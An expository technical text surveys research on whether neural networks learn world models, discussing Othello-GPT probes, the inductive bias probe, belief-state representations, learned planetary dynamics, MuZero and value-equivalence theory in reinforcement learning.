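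To test whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the network's activity. Linear probes misclassified more than 20 per cent of squares, but slightly more flexible probes misclassified only 1.7 per cent. The researchers then altered the network's activity until the probe's classification of one square changed to a different colour. Measured against the legal moves on the altered board, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors before the change and 0.12 after it. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach.

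Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict each disc's colour. Othello-GPT instead represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. If the current player's disc is +1 and the opponent's is −1, and Black to move is +1 and White to move is −1, then the disc's colour is the product of the two numbers, which a linear probe can't compute. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to tell "mine" from "yours" and "empty", the probes were right for up to 99.6 per cent of squares, so the earlier choice of labels had made an almost complete board look badly distorted. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that such probes succeed even on a network with one layer.

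Othello-GPT can sometimes predict legal moves without first computing the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that a simpler rule may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Changing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these late positions, so it probably uses both the board and the simpler rule.

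### Random games and championship games

Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 112,000 championship games, in which people played to win. The network's top prediction was an illegal move 5.17 per cent of the time, and the best probe was wrong for 9.4 per cent of squares.

The two networks also used the board differently. For each square, Li and colleagues changed the represented disc and measured how much the probability of the network's preferred move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the network trained on championship games, as expected if it predicted strategically good moves.

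The network trained on championship games may represent the board less accurately because it had less training data, rather than because the games had a strategic purpose. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) counts 132,588 championship games and 23.8 million random ones, with an average length of about 60 moves in both collections. Championship games also cover fewer kinds of position. The difference in which squares matter is better evidence for an effect of purpose than the difference in probe error, since a shortage of data wouldn't obviously make a network use more of the board. Training a third network on 112,000 random games would show how much of the probe error comes from the amount of data.

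### The inductive bias probe

Probes show that Othello-GPT represents the board, but they don't show whether the network would rely on that representation when learning something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the inductive bias probe to test this. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalizations over others when the examples fit more than one.

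The researcher first chooses a reference description $\phi$, which assigns a state, such as a board, to each input, such as a list of moves. The researcher then creates a task by giving every state a random label, 0 or 1, and retrains a copy of the network on a few labelled inputs. For Othello, Vafa and colleagues did this for 100 tasks with 100 examples each, starting each time from the same pretrained network. Each retrained copy then predicted labels for inputs outside its training set.

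No single prediction counts as right or wrong. The researcher instead checks how often the copies give the same label to two inputs, $x$ and $x'$. If $f$ is a retrained copy, the two scores are

$$I_R = P\big(f(x)=f(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big), \qquad I_D = 1-P\big(f(x)=f(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big).$$

The first measures whether the network respects state, meaning that it gives the same label to inputs in the same state. The second measures whether it distinguishes state, meaning that it does not link the labels of different states. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

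In the square of four intersections from the previous section, taxis at A and D can only go east, while B and C each have their own set of legal moves. This example assumes that several routes lead to each intersection and that all pairs of different intersections count equally. Two unrelated random labels agree half the time, so the table shows the rescaled scores $2I_R-1$ and $2I_D$.

| What the network's labels depend on | Respects state | Distinguishes state |
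|---|---|---|
| The intersection | 1 | 1 |
| The set of legal next moves | 1 | 0.83 |
| The exact route | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing, so all routes get one label | 1 | 0 |

A network that relies on legal moves always gives A and D the same label. The labels for the other five pairs agree half the time, so the average agreement is $(1+5\times 0.5)/6 = 0.583$, and the second score is $2(1-0.583)=0.83$. The last two rows show why neither score is very informative alone.

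### The Othello scores

Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to a transformer and to four kinds of network that process a sequence step by step and carry a running summary forward. After pretraining on Othello, the transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time, and the lowest figure among the five networks was 99.2 per cent. These exact values come from the appendix, though the main text once gives about 90 per cent. For comparison, they ran the probe on networks with random starting weights.

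The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which the networks were retrained to report whether Black or White has more discs. In each cell, the first number is for the untrained network and the second is for the pretrained one.

| Network | Respects state | Distinguishes state | Correct on who has more discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 | 75.4% → 95.6% |
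| RNN | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 | 75.5% → 79.2% |
| LSTM | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 | 78.6% → 90.1% |
| Mamba | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 | 81.6% → 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 | 82.1% → 97.0% |

Pretraining left the transformer no better at respecting boards and made it worse at distinguishing them. The other four networks became better at respecting boards but worse at distinguishing them. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks don't base new learning on the board, even though almost all the moves they play are legal.

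The last column casts doubt on this conclusion. The number of discs of each colour depends on the board, and pretraining helped every network learn it. The transformer improved the most, even though both of its scores had fallen.

Vafa and colleagues nevertheless report that networks with better scores transfer better to such tasks. They give correlations of up to 0.97 between transfer and the ratio $I_R/(1-I_D)$, but omit the signs. Recalculating them from the published scores of all ten networks gives −0.48 for accuracy in judging which player has more discs and −0.96 for a task about discs along the edge, so networks with a higher ratio learned these tasks less well. Much of the negative correlation is due to the untrained RNN. Its labels for different boards were almost unrelated, which makes its ratio about 23, while every other network's is below 5. The score for respecting state, however,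 correlates with accuracy in the expected direction, at 0.53 to 0.77 across three tasks.

### Boards that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues propose that if the networks don't generalize by board, they may generalize by something coarser, the set of legal next moves. For example, the first four squares of a row, starting at the edge of the board, could be M Y Y _ or M M Y _, where M is the current player's disc and Y is the opponent's. In both cases, the only legal move along the row is to play on the empty square. The boards differ, but a network that has to predict only the next move doesn't need to distinguish them at this step.

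They first tested pretrained networks by retraining them to output the whole board. Mamba networks often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the true one. In this example, a network might output M M Y _ instead of M Y Y _. Vafa and colleagues take this as a sign that the network recovers only enough of the board to work out the next move. However, many discs don't affect the current legal moves, so some wrong boards would have the right legal moves by chance. Comparing the networks' wrong boards with boards that have the same number of random errors would show how many matches to expect by chance.

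The second test is more precise. It uses the next-token partition, which groups states that allow exactly the same next tokens. On the taxi square the groups are {A, D}, {B} and {C}. Vafa and colleagues split the score for distinguishing states in two, one for pairs of different states within a group and one for pairs from different groups. A network that distinguished states only by their legal next moves would score 0 within groups and 1 between them. The Othello transformer scored 0.458 within groups and 0.625 between them. The between-group score was higher in all five networks, and also in a simpler task where an agent moves along a line of five positions.

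This is evidence that the transformer tends to group boards by their legal moves, but it doesn't explain the low overall score. The transformer scored 0.624 on all pairs of different boards and 0.625 on pairs with different legal moves, so pairs with the same legal moves must have made up about 1 per cent of the total or less. Nearly all the failures to distinguish boards therefore involved pairs with different legal moves.

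The tendency itself could also arise because boards with the same legal moves probably have more discs in common than other pairs, and any network might treat similar boards alike. The published split covers only pretrained networks, so there is no untrained baseline to rule this out. The Othello tests also cover only the first ten moves of a game, because Vafa and colleagues needed many different move sequences that lead to the same board.

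### Why a next-token predictor should keep more

A network that merged every pair of states with the same next tokens would soon make mistakes. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, explain why with sources that move between hidden states and emit tokens as they go. A reader who observes only the tokens can at best hold a belief state, a list $\eta$ of probabilities for the hidden states. After token $x$, the correct new belief is

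$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $T^{(x)}$ is a table of the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One of their examples is a source that repeats a simple cycle: a 0, then a 1, then a random 0 or 1. A reader who starts at an unknown point in the cycle and sees 01 knows that the random digit comes next, because if the 0 had been the random digit, another 0 would have followed it. A reader who sees 10 instead can't tell whether the next digit is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both readers should give 0 and 1 equal probability of coming next.

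Suppose the next token is 0. The first reader knows another 0 must follow, while the second knows a 1 must follow. If both had stored the same summary, they could only guess. Merging the two belief states doesn't increase the loss on the next token, but it increases the loss on the token after that by about 0.66 bits, averaged over both possible next tokens.

Shai and colleagues tested a harder source, which emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. A linear map recovered the belief states from a small transformer's activations when it used all the layers together. Distances between the recovered states closely matched distances between the true belief states ($R^2$ of 0.95) but poorly matched differences in next-token probabilities (0.31). So the transformer represented distinctions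 between belief states that weren't needed to predict the next token alone.

No single layer contained all these distinctions, and the last layer had lost many of them. The last layer only has to produce the next token, so it can drop information that matters only for later tokens. The same pattern is milder in Othello-GPT, where the error of Li and colleagues' flexible probes rose from 1.7 to 4.6 per cent in the last layer. Probing only the last layer would therefore exaggerate the distortion in both networks.

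Othello has no hidden information, so Shai and colleagues identify its belief states with its boards. Two boards with the same legal moves usually lead to different legal moves later, so training on next-token prediction encourages a model to represent them differently. This is consistent with the accuracy of the board probes. Training a model only to predict the winner would not provide the same incentive. The next section examines whether agents trained on reward discard such information.

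The argument is less strict for transformers than for networks that carry a running summary, because a transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens and could in principle recompute the state when needed. Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-digit source perfectly without representing belief states linearly. Their sources have only three to five hidden states, whereas no network's activations could hold a probability for every possible Othello board.

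### When merging costs nothing

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves exactly which states a next-token predictor can merge for free. Let $P_w(\cdot\mid c)$ be the true next-token probabilities in state $w$ after text $c$. If an encoding merges states into groups $x$, and $\pi_x$ is the probability of each group, the lowest loss it can reach exceeds the best possible loss by

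$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\sum_x \pi_x\,\mathrm{JS}\big(P_w(\cdot\mid c): w \in x\big)\Big].$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) measures how much the predictions within a group differ, giving more weight to more probable states, and is zero only if the predictions are all the same. Merging states therefore adds no loss only if they give the same next-token probabilities in essentially every text that occurs in training. A single board on which two states' predictions differ is enough to separate them, if it occurs often enough in training to affect the loss.

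The theorem describes the best possible solution, which real training may not reach. In the repeating cycle, merging adds 0.66 bits to the loss at a prediction that comes up all the time. If the same confusion mattered for only one prediction in a thousand, it would add less than 0.001 bits to the average loss. Dalla Riva shows that pressure towards simplicity first removes distinctions that lower the loss this little. Vakalis's hidden coefficient, which would have lowered the loss only slightly, fits this pattern.

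So we should expect the results of Shai and colleagues when the training sequences often continue in ways that distinguish one state from others, and the network has enough capacity to represent the difference. Grouping states by legal moves is more likely when the states rarely diverge, when capacity is limited, or near the network's output. Random Othello games constantly expose differences between boards, so complete merging is unlikely. A network trained on a narrow set of expert openings could merge many more boards with little loss of predictive accuracy.

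### What retraining measures

The results from the board probes and the inductive bias probe can both be right, because the probes measure different things. The board probes read a frozen network, while the inductive bias probe changes the network's weights and measures which generalizations it learns easily with a small amount of training. Dalla Riva's theorem applies to frozen networks, because adapting a network to a task changes its encoding.

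When Vafa and colleagues increased the number of retraining examples for a single pretrained transformer from 10 to 500, its score for distinguishing boards rose from 0.363 to 0.853, and its score for respecting them fell from 0.862 to 0.578. The pretrained network was identical each time, so these changes can't come from differences in what it had stored.

Random labels can also produce a low second score for a network that represents all 64 squares perfectly. Suppose the network learns new tasks by weighing the squares. After 100 examples, it will usually give the same label to two boards that differ by one disc, because they are so similar. The second score counts this as a failure to distinguish state. Similarly, a network that stores exact positions on the road would tend to give 4.0 and 4.1 the same label. Tasks whose labels change gradually with the state would avoid this problem.

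Vafa and colleagues have a reasonable answer to the general objection. People use large pretrained models by adapting them to new tasks, so how they adapt matters in its own right. Their test also doesn't depend on how the network encodes the board, so it would give the same result whether the reference labeled the discs "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours", a choice that had made the linear probes' results misleading.

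What a network stores is also related in practice to how easily it adapts. Gupta and Leslie (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained transformers to solve Rubik's Cubes by predicting moves. When they added an objective of predicting the cube's state, probes read the state more accurately and interventions steered the networks more easily. With a fixed amount of fine-tuning, probe accuracy strongly predicted how much the networks gained from later training on reward. The experiment is also a better test of purpose than the Othello experiments, because it changed the training objective.

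### A planet's path without its force law

Vafa and colleagues' best-known case concerns planetary orbits, which Johannes Kepler described in the early seventeenth century as ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained these orbits with a force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the sun and the planet and $r$ is the distance between them. Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict a planet's path, but Newton's law also applies to many other problems.

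The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the planets' next positions. The model predicted positions in new solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then ran a version of the inductive bias probe, retraining copies of the model on invented labels that were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The copies often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

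Next they retrained the transformer to predict the size of the gravitational force. They took five samples of its predictions and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits the data. The search returned a different false law each time, including

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad F \propto \sin\!\left(r+8569.2+\frac{1}{m_1}\right).$$

The first doesn't contain distance. A simple method given the true masses and positions led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the data were good enough to find it.

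Vafa and colleagues infer that the transformer relies on a collection of local rules rather than one general law. The five formulas are weaker evidence for this than they look, because they all came from predictions by the same retrained network. If no short formula fits those predictions well, the search may return a different poorly fitting formula for each sample. The formulas do show that the retrained network didn't follow Newton's law.

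A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit around a much heavier star, so a network could omit it and still predict positions well. This omission would be a plausible case of distortion by purpose, but it can't explain the whole failure. In one test, the researchers scaled the forces for each planet so that its mass no longer mattered, and the network still predicted them poorly. A new network trained on pairs of bodies with comparable masses gave similar results.

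### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the network. The original transformer divides each coordinate into 7,000 bins and starts with an unrelated random vector for each one, so it has to learn which bins are neighbours. A linear probe on these vectors after training recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. In small experiments with sine waves, they found that doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map of the coordinates. They think the poor map prevents the network from learning the force law. That seems too strong, since the same network predicts positions almost perfectly and may store the map in a form that a linear probe can't read.

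They then trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that the networks learned to correct small errors. The result depended on how many past positions each network received. With only two, the network needs something equivalent to a force. If $\mathbf r_t$ is the current position, $\Delta t$ the time step and $\mathbf a_t$ the acceleration due to gravity, then

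$$\mathbf r_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}+(\Delta t)^2\,\mathbf a_t.$$

For a circular orbit of radius 1 in their units and a time step of 0.2, leaving out the last term gives an error of 0.04, and including it reduces the error about 300-fold. A network given 100 past positions can instead work out the ellipse and continue along it.

Linear probe results matched this reasoning. With a history of two positions, probes recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 and the parameters of the ellipse with about 0.9. With 100 positions, the values were about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. The longer history also gave more accurate predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, so better prediction favoured Kepler's description over Newton's.

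The missing force is not purpose-driven distortion by the definition used here. Liu and colleagues' networks were all trained to predict the next position in the same kind of orbit, and the force became easy to read when the available history changed. The objective still mattered in a weaker sense, because a network could meet it without computing a force. The original transformer did not form Newton's compact model, but it may have formed another, as Liu and colleagues' long-history networks did in a simpler world with one planet, one time step and a star of fixed mass.

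It also remains unclear how much of the failure came from the retraining. The subtitle of *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), "Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics", suggests that fine-tuning can damage the knowledge it is meant to reveal. Liu and colleagues avoided this risk by freezing their networks, but a probe can't show that a network would apply a force to a new problem. Running the inductive bias probe on their two-position network would help settle this. If that network also produced false force laws after retraining, the inductive bias probe would be missing physics that a linear probe can read almost perfectly.

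## MuZero and models trained to predict value

The networks in the previous section had to predict everything in their sequences, so merging two boards or two belief states usually raised the loss sooner or later. An agent trained on reward only has to know enough to act well. At each step, such an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, for example 1 point for winning a game. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect from then on,

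$$v_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots\big],$$

where $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the coming rewards and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Planning means using a model to work out where different actions would lead before choosing one.

### MuZero's three functions

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, an agent that learns its own model for planning. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, needed the exact rules of the game to look ahead. MuZero instead learns three functions:

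$$s^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad (r^k,s^k)=g(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad (p^k,v^k)=f(s^k).$$

The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far, such as screen images, into an internal state $s^0$. The dynamics function $g$ takes an internal state and a possible action $a^k$, and predicts the immediate reward and the next internal state. The prediction function $f$ estimates the policy and the value from an internal state. By applying $g$ repeatedly, MuZero can explore possible futures without new observations. It uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose which futures to explore, running 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games.

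In training, MuZero replays a stretch of real play. It encodes the first observation with $h$, feeds the actions that the agent really took into $g$ for $K=5$ steps, and minimizes

$$\ell_t=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k},r^k)+\ell^v(z_{t+k},v^k)+\ell^p(\pi_{t+k},p^k)\Big]+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The three terms in brackets penalize errors in the reward, the value and the policy. Their targets are the observed reward $u$, an estimate $z$ of the value based on later play, and the policy $\pi$ that the search produced. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small. No term compares $s^k$ with the true state, or even with the encoding of the observation that arrived $k$ steps later. Schrittwieser and colleagues omitted such a comparison so that the model could use its capacity for what matters in planning. MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength in Go, and it achieved the best median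 score at the time across 57 Atari games.

### Merging states without changing any value

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is either far from its charger or next to it. A lamp in the room switches between on and off at every step, whatever the robot does. The robot can go, which moves it one place closer, or wait. It earns 1 for reaching the charger, where it then stays, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the robot always goes, the value is 1 next to the charger and 0.9 far from it, whether the lamp is on or off. A model can therefore predict both values perfectly if it merges the "on" and "off" versions of each place, or even if its lamp never changes.

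Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. They start from the Bellman operator, which looks one step ahead:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,A)+\gamma\, v(S')\big].$$

Here $A$ is the action that the policy takes, $S'$ is the next state, and $v$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Let $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ be the same calculation with the model's rewards and transitions in place of the real ones. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

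$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v=\mathcal{T}_\pi v\quad\text{for all } \pi\in\Pi \text{ and } v\in\mathcal{V}.$$

A year later, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) proposed a condition that involves only true values. A model is proper value equivalent if $\tilde v_\pi=v_\pi$ for every policy in $\Pi$, where $\tilde v_\pi$ is the value the policy would have if the model were the real environment. The paper also showed that, under mild assumptions, minimizing MuZero's loss amounts to minimizing an upper bound on the error in these values, so the theory roughly describes what MuZero is trained to do.

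### A broader purpose leaves less room for distortion

Another policy goes only when the lamp is on. The table compares its true values with the values it would have if the lamp never changed.

| State | True value | Value if the lamp never changes |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the charger, lamp on | 1 | 1 |
| Next to the charger, lamp off | 0.9 | 0 |
| Far, lamp on | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Far, lamp off | 0.73 | 0 |

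The model with the unchanging lamp is no longer acceptable, because it predicts that a robot waiting in the dark will wait forever. The merged model can't represent this policy at all. The environment and its rewards are the same as before, but the model now has to evaluate one more policy.

Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of value-equivalent models and never excludes the true one. They also put a limit on how many numbers in the model remain free. If the rewards are known, and the environment has $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, then matching $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions leaves at most

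$$|\mathcal{S}|\,\big(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|-mk\big)$$

free numbers. Counting the charger as a place, the robot's world has six states and two actions. With no value requirements, its transition probabilities contain 60 free numbers. If the model has to match the policies "always go" and "always wait", the limit is 36 for three functions and 0 for six, which leaves only the true model. Six independent functions have to include some that depend on the lamp, even though no reward does.

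Proper value equivalence allows more models because it doesn't require them to match such arbitrary functions. Every policy has a value of 0 once the robot is at the charger, so a model can predict anything about the lamp there and still match the values of all policies. Grimm and colleagues proved that planning with any such model gives an optimal policy in the real environment, even if the model is wrong about part of the world. But this guarantee requires the model to match the value of every deterministic policy. If it doesn't match one of them, it might undervalue that policy, which might be the only optimal one.

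In the 2020 paper, Grimm and colleagues also tested whether a narrower purpose helps a model with limited capacity. They collected data with random actions in small environments, such as a four-room maze and a game of catching a falling object. They then trained models of restricted size either to be value equivalent or to predict the next state as accurately as possible. Planning with the value-equivalent models earned more reward, especially when the models were very restricted. Both kinds of model had the same data and capacity, so the objective caused the difference. But the researchers measured only reward and did not examine which facts each model got wrong.

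### Planned states drift away from observed ones

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, looked inside small MuZero agents. In their main environment, MountainCar, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. Its true state consists of a position and a velocity, and the agent's internal state had four numbers, which they plotted in three dimensions using PCA.

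The plot showed most of the true state space, even though the loss didn't refer to position or velocity, but it stretched some regions and compressed others. States with almost the same position and velocity were far apart if their values were very different. For example, the car might be just fast enough to get out of the valley in one state and just too slow in the other. De Vries and colleagues interpret the arrangement as placing states close together when the car can easily get from one to the other. Because MountainCar has a single goal, such states also tend to have similar values, so the plot can't show whether the agent arranged states by value or by how easily the car can move between them.

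They then represented one successful run in two ways. First, they encoded every real observation with $h$. Then they encoded only the first observation and used $g$ to predict the later internal states from the actions. Both paths represented the same run, but the predicted path moved into a different region of the internal space, and this happened repeatedly across experiments. A probe trained on encoded observations could therefore misread the states MuZero uses while planning, even if it was accurate on the observations themselves.

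The missing term in the loss explains the drift. When de Vries and colleagues added a penalty for the distance between the predicted state and the encoding of the real observation, the two paths stayed much closer together. The environment and the network were the same, so this is purpose-driven distortion. A milder version of the remedy trained an extra network to reconstruct observations from the predicted states. Both additions made the agents learn faster in MountainCar, where rewards are rare, but neither clearly helped in CartPole, a task of balancing a pole in which rewards come at every step. (The next section returns to the amount of information in the training signal under the name "supervision rank".)

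The predictions were still useful even though they drifted away from the encodings. In a blindfold test, agents saw the true state only at intervals and otherwise relied on their own predictions. All the agents still solved MountainCar with an observation every 10 steps. Performance declined with longer gaps, except for one agent with the distance penalty, which could handle gaps of 200 steps. Each agent had only one run, so the ranking is uncertain.

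### Wrong values for unfamiliar plans

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether MuZero's model is value equivalent in practice. They trained 30 agents on CartPole, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given state and sequence of actions, they compared the discounted sum of rewards the model predicted with the sum the actions would actually earn.

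The model was accurate over a few steps of the agent's own behaviour, but its errors grew steadily up to the training horizon, the longest tested (10 steps in CartPole and Lunar Lander, 5 in Breakout). So the model wasn't fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected its data.

He et al. next tested the model on every possible sequence of eight actions in CartPole and of four actions in the other two games. The model made larger errors on sequences the agent was less likely to choose. They also saved copies of each agent during training and used the model from one stage to evaluate the policy from another. In CartPole and Lunar Lander, early models were badly wrong about the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits how much an agent can improve by planning, since the search may overlook a good plan if the model undervalues it.

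MuZero still plays well partly because its search rarely tries unfamiliar plans. At each internal state $z$, the search picks the action $a$ with the highest score

$$Q(z,a)+c\,\pi_\theta(a\mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}.$$

$Q$ is the action's estimated value so far, $N$ counts how often the search has tried each action, and $c$ starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly. The policy prior, $\pi_\theta$, is the probability that the policy network gives to the action before any search.

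Suppose a search is choosing between two actions, one with an estimated value of 0.6 and one that it has not tried and counts as 0. If the prior gives each a probability of 0.5, the search tries the second action after three simulations of the first. If the prior gives the second action a probability of 0.01, the search tries it only after about 2,150 simulations of the first. MuZero's board-game searches use 800 simulations, so they would never try the second action, and errors in the model's predictions for it could not affect the agent's choice.

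He and colleagues made the search depend more on the model by replacing the policy prior with equal probabilities for all actions and the value network's estimates with simulated random play. The search then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In CartPole it partly worked, but much worse than the same search with a perfect model. With the policy prior, planning improved on the policy network alone in CartPole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. In CartPole, the researchers confirmed that the prior kept the search close to action sequences whose values the model predicted more accurately.

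These results look less favourable than those in Go, where Schrittwieser and colleagues found that search worked as well with MuZero's learned model as with the true rules, for searches of up to 10 seconds per move. But those searches also used the policy prior, so they don't show how well the model would do on moves that MuZero would never search.

He and colleagues' experiments also can't show whether the value objective caused the errors. An agent mostly collects data about what it already does, so a model trained to reconstruct every observation might fail on the same unfamiliar plans. The taxi routes posed the same problem, because purpose and coverage changed together. He and colleagues leave the comparison with other objectives to future work. When an agent gathers its own data, the purpose can also affect the model indirectly, by determining which parts of the environment the data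 covers.

### When the best model is optimistic

MuZero's targets are meant to be accurate, even if they cover only part of the world. Other objectives reward a model for being inaccurate. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, trained a model and a policy on the same objective, a lower bound on the logarithm of the expected return (the total discounted reward). If $p(\tau)$ is the true probability of a course of events $\tau$ and $R(\tau)$ is its return, the model that maximizes this bound gives it the probability

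$$q^*(\tau)=\frac{p(\tau)\,R(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'}p(\tau')\,R(\tau')}.$$

Suppose a robot's move has two equally likely outcomes, with returns of 3 and 1. The best model gives the better outcome a probability of 0.75. That probability implies an average return of 2.5, but the true average is 2.

The policy avoids this error because it trains on a corrected reward, which in this one-step example is $\log R+\log(p/q^*)$. This equals $\log 3+\log(0.5/0.75)=\log 2$ for the good outcome and $\log 1+\log(0.5/0.25)=\log 2$ for the bad one. The correction lowers the reward for events that the model makes too likely, so the model's optimism no longer inflates the estimate of the return. In practice, $p$ is unknown, so Eysenbach and colleagues estimate the ratio with a classifier trained to distinguish real transitions from the model's.

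They tested the method in a 10-by-10 grid where random noise pushed the agent towards neighbouring squares with equal probability. In the learned model, the noise pushed it towards the goal. An agent trained with this model found the goal faster than one trained with a perfect model using Q-learning, a standard method. The researchers attribute the faster learning to the model's optimism, which makes the reward easier to find. They also reused the optimistic model for other goals in the same grid. It didn't slow learning on dissimilar goals, and could speed up learning on difficult goals similar to the original.

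Similar errors appeared in simulated robots. In a task where an arm has to push a puck, the model predicted that the puck would slide towards the arm before the arm touched it. In a running task, the model overestimated the chance that a robot that had tripped would stay upright. These tasks contain no randomness, so in theory the best model would be exact. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the networks' limited capacity made the movements effectively random for the model, which allowed its predictions to be optimistic. In these larger tasks, they trained the policy on the ordinary reward without the correction, which discouraged exploration, so nothing compensated for the model's errors.

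A probe would miss this kind of distortion, because the model could represent the positions of the arm and puck perfectly and still mispredict what happens next. To find it, a researcher has to compare the model's predicted transitions with real ones and check whether the errors tend to favour high reward.

### The argument that agents discard the rest

In online discussions of Othello-GPT, some people have argued that an agent optimized for reward will eventually lose any knowledge that doesn't affect value. They imagine a version of Othello in which the first player can win by pressing a button. The best agent learns to press the button and nothing about Othello. Their other example is an endgame table, a database of perfect moves for chess positions with few pieces. The program that built the table needed a model of chess, but the finished table contains only the answers.

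The same people accept that a large, general model might keep most of its knowledge if engineers put it in a robot, because it has spare capacity and training would stop well before the limit. They worry more about distillation, in which engineers train a small model to copy a large one's behaviour on a particular job. The small model might act just as well but lack some of the large one's concepts. Researchers could then find a concept in the large model, perhaps one they wanted to use as a safety criterion, and discover that the deployed model lacked it.

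Critics reply that the argument depends on what happens in the limit. Many networks can carry out the same optimal policy, some with a detailed world model and some with rules of thumb, so the result depends on which of these training tends to produce. The theory of value equivalence supports this reply, because it allows a model to leave out the lamp but doesn't require it to, since the true model is also value equivalent. Something else, such as limited capacity or a pressure towards simplicity, has to remove the unneeded information.

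The Othello evidence for the argument is weak. It comes from a network that Li and colleagues trained on championship games. The network's representation of the board is less accurate, but that may be because it trained on fewer games. It also learned to predict moves and never trained on reward.

The MountainCar result doesn't settle the question either. MuZero kept most of the true state, but position and velocity both affect the value, so there was nothing irrelevant to discard. A direct test would be to add something like the lamp to an environment and train agents of several sizes on reward. Probes could then show whether the agents still represent the lamp after long training, and whether smaller copies distilled from them do.

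### Agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that any agent that performs close to optimally on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals, such as bringing the environment into a particular state, must have learned an accurate predictive model of that environment. The proof assumes the agent can observe the full state, and that what happens next depends only on this state and the agent's action.

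The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. As a simplified example, suppose a robot pushes a door ten times and each push succeeds with an unknown probability. Before it starts, we ask it to bet on whether more than $k$ pushes will succeed, for several values of $k$. A competent robot will bet on the more likely result. If it bets that more than 6 pushes will succeed but bets against more than 7, the probability must be between about 0.65 and 0.74. With more pushes, the range narrows. Enough bets like this can reveal how the whole environment behaves, even if the agent never produces an explicit prediction.

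This is consistent with value equivalence. A robot that only has to reach its charger can ignore the lamp, but one that may also have to arrive while the lamp is on can't ignore it. A varied set of goals rules out inaccurate models, much as a large set of policies and functions does in Grimm and colleagues' work. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent trained only to win at Go, because that agent has a single goal.

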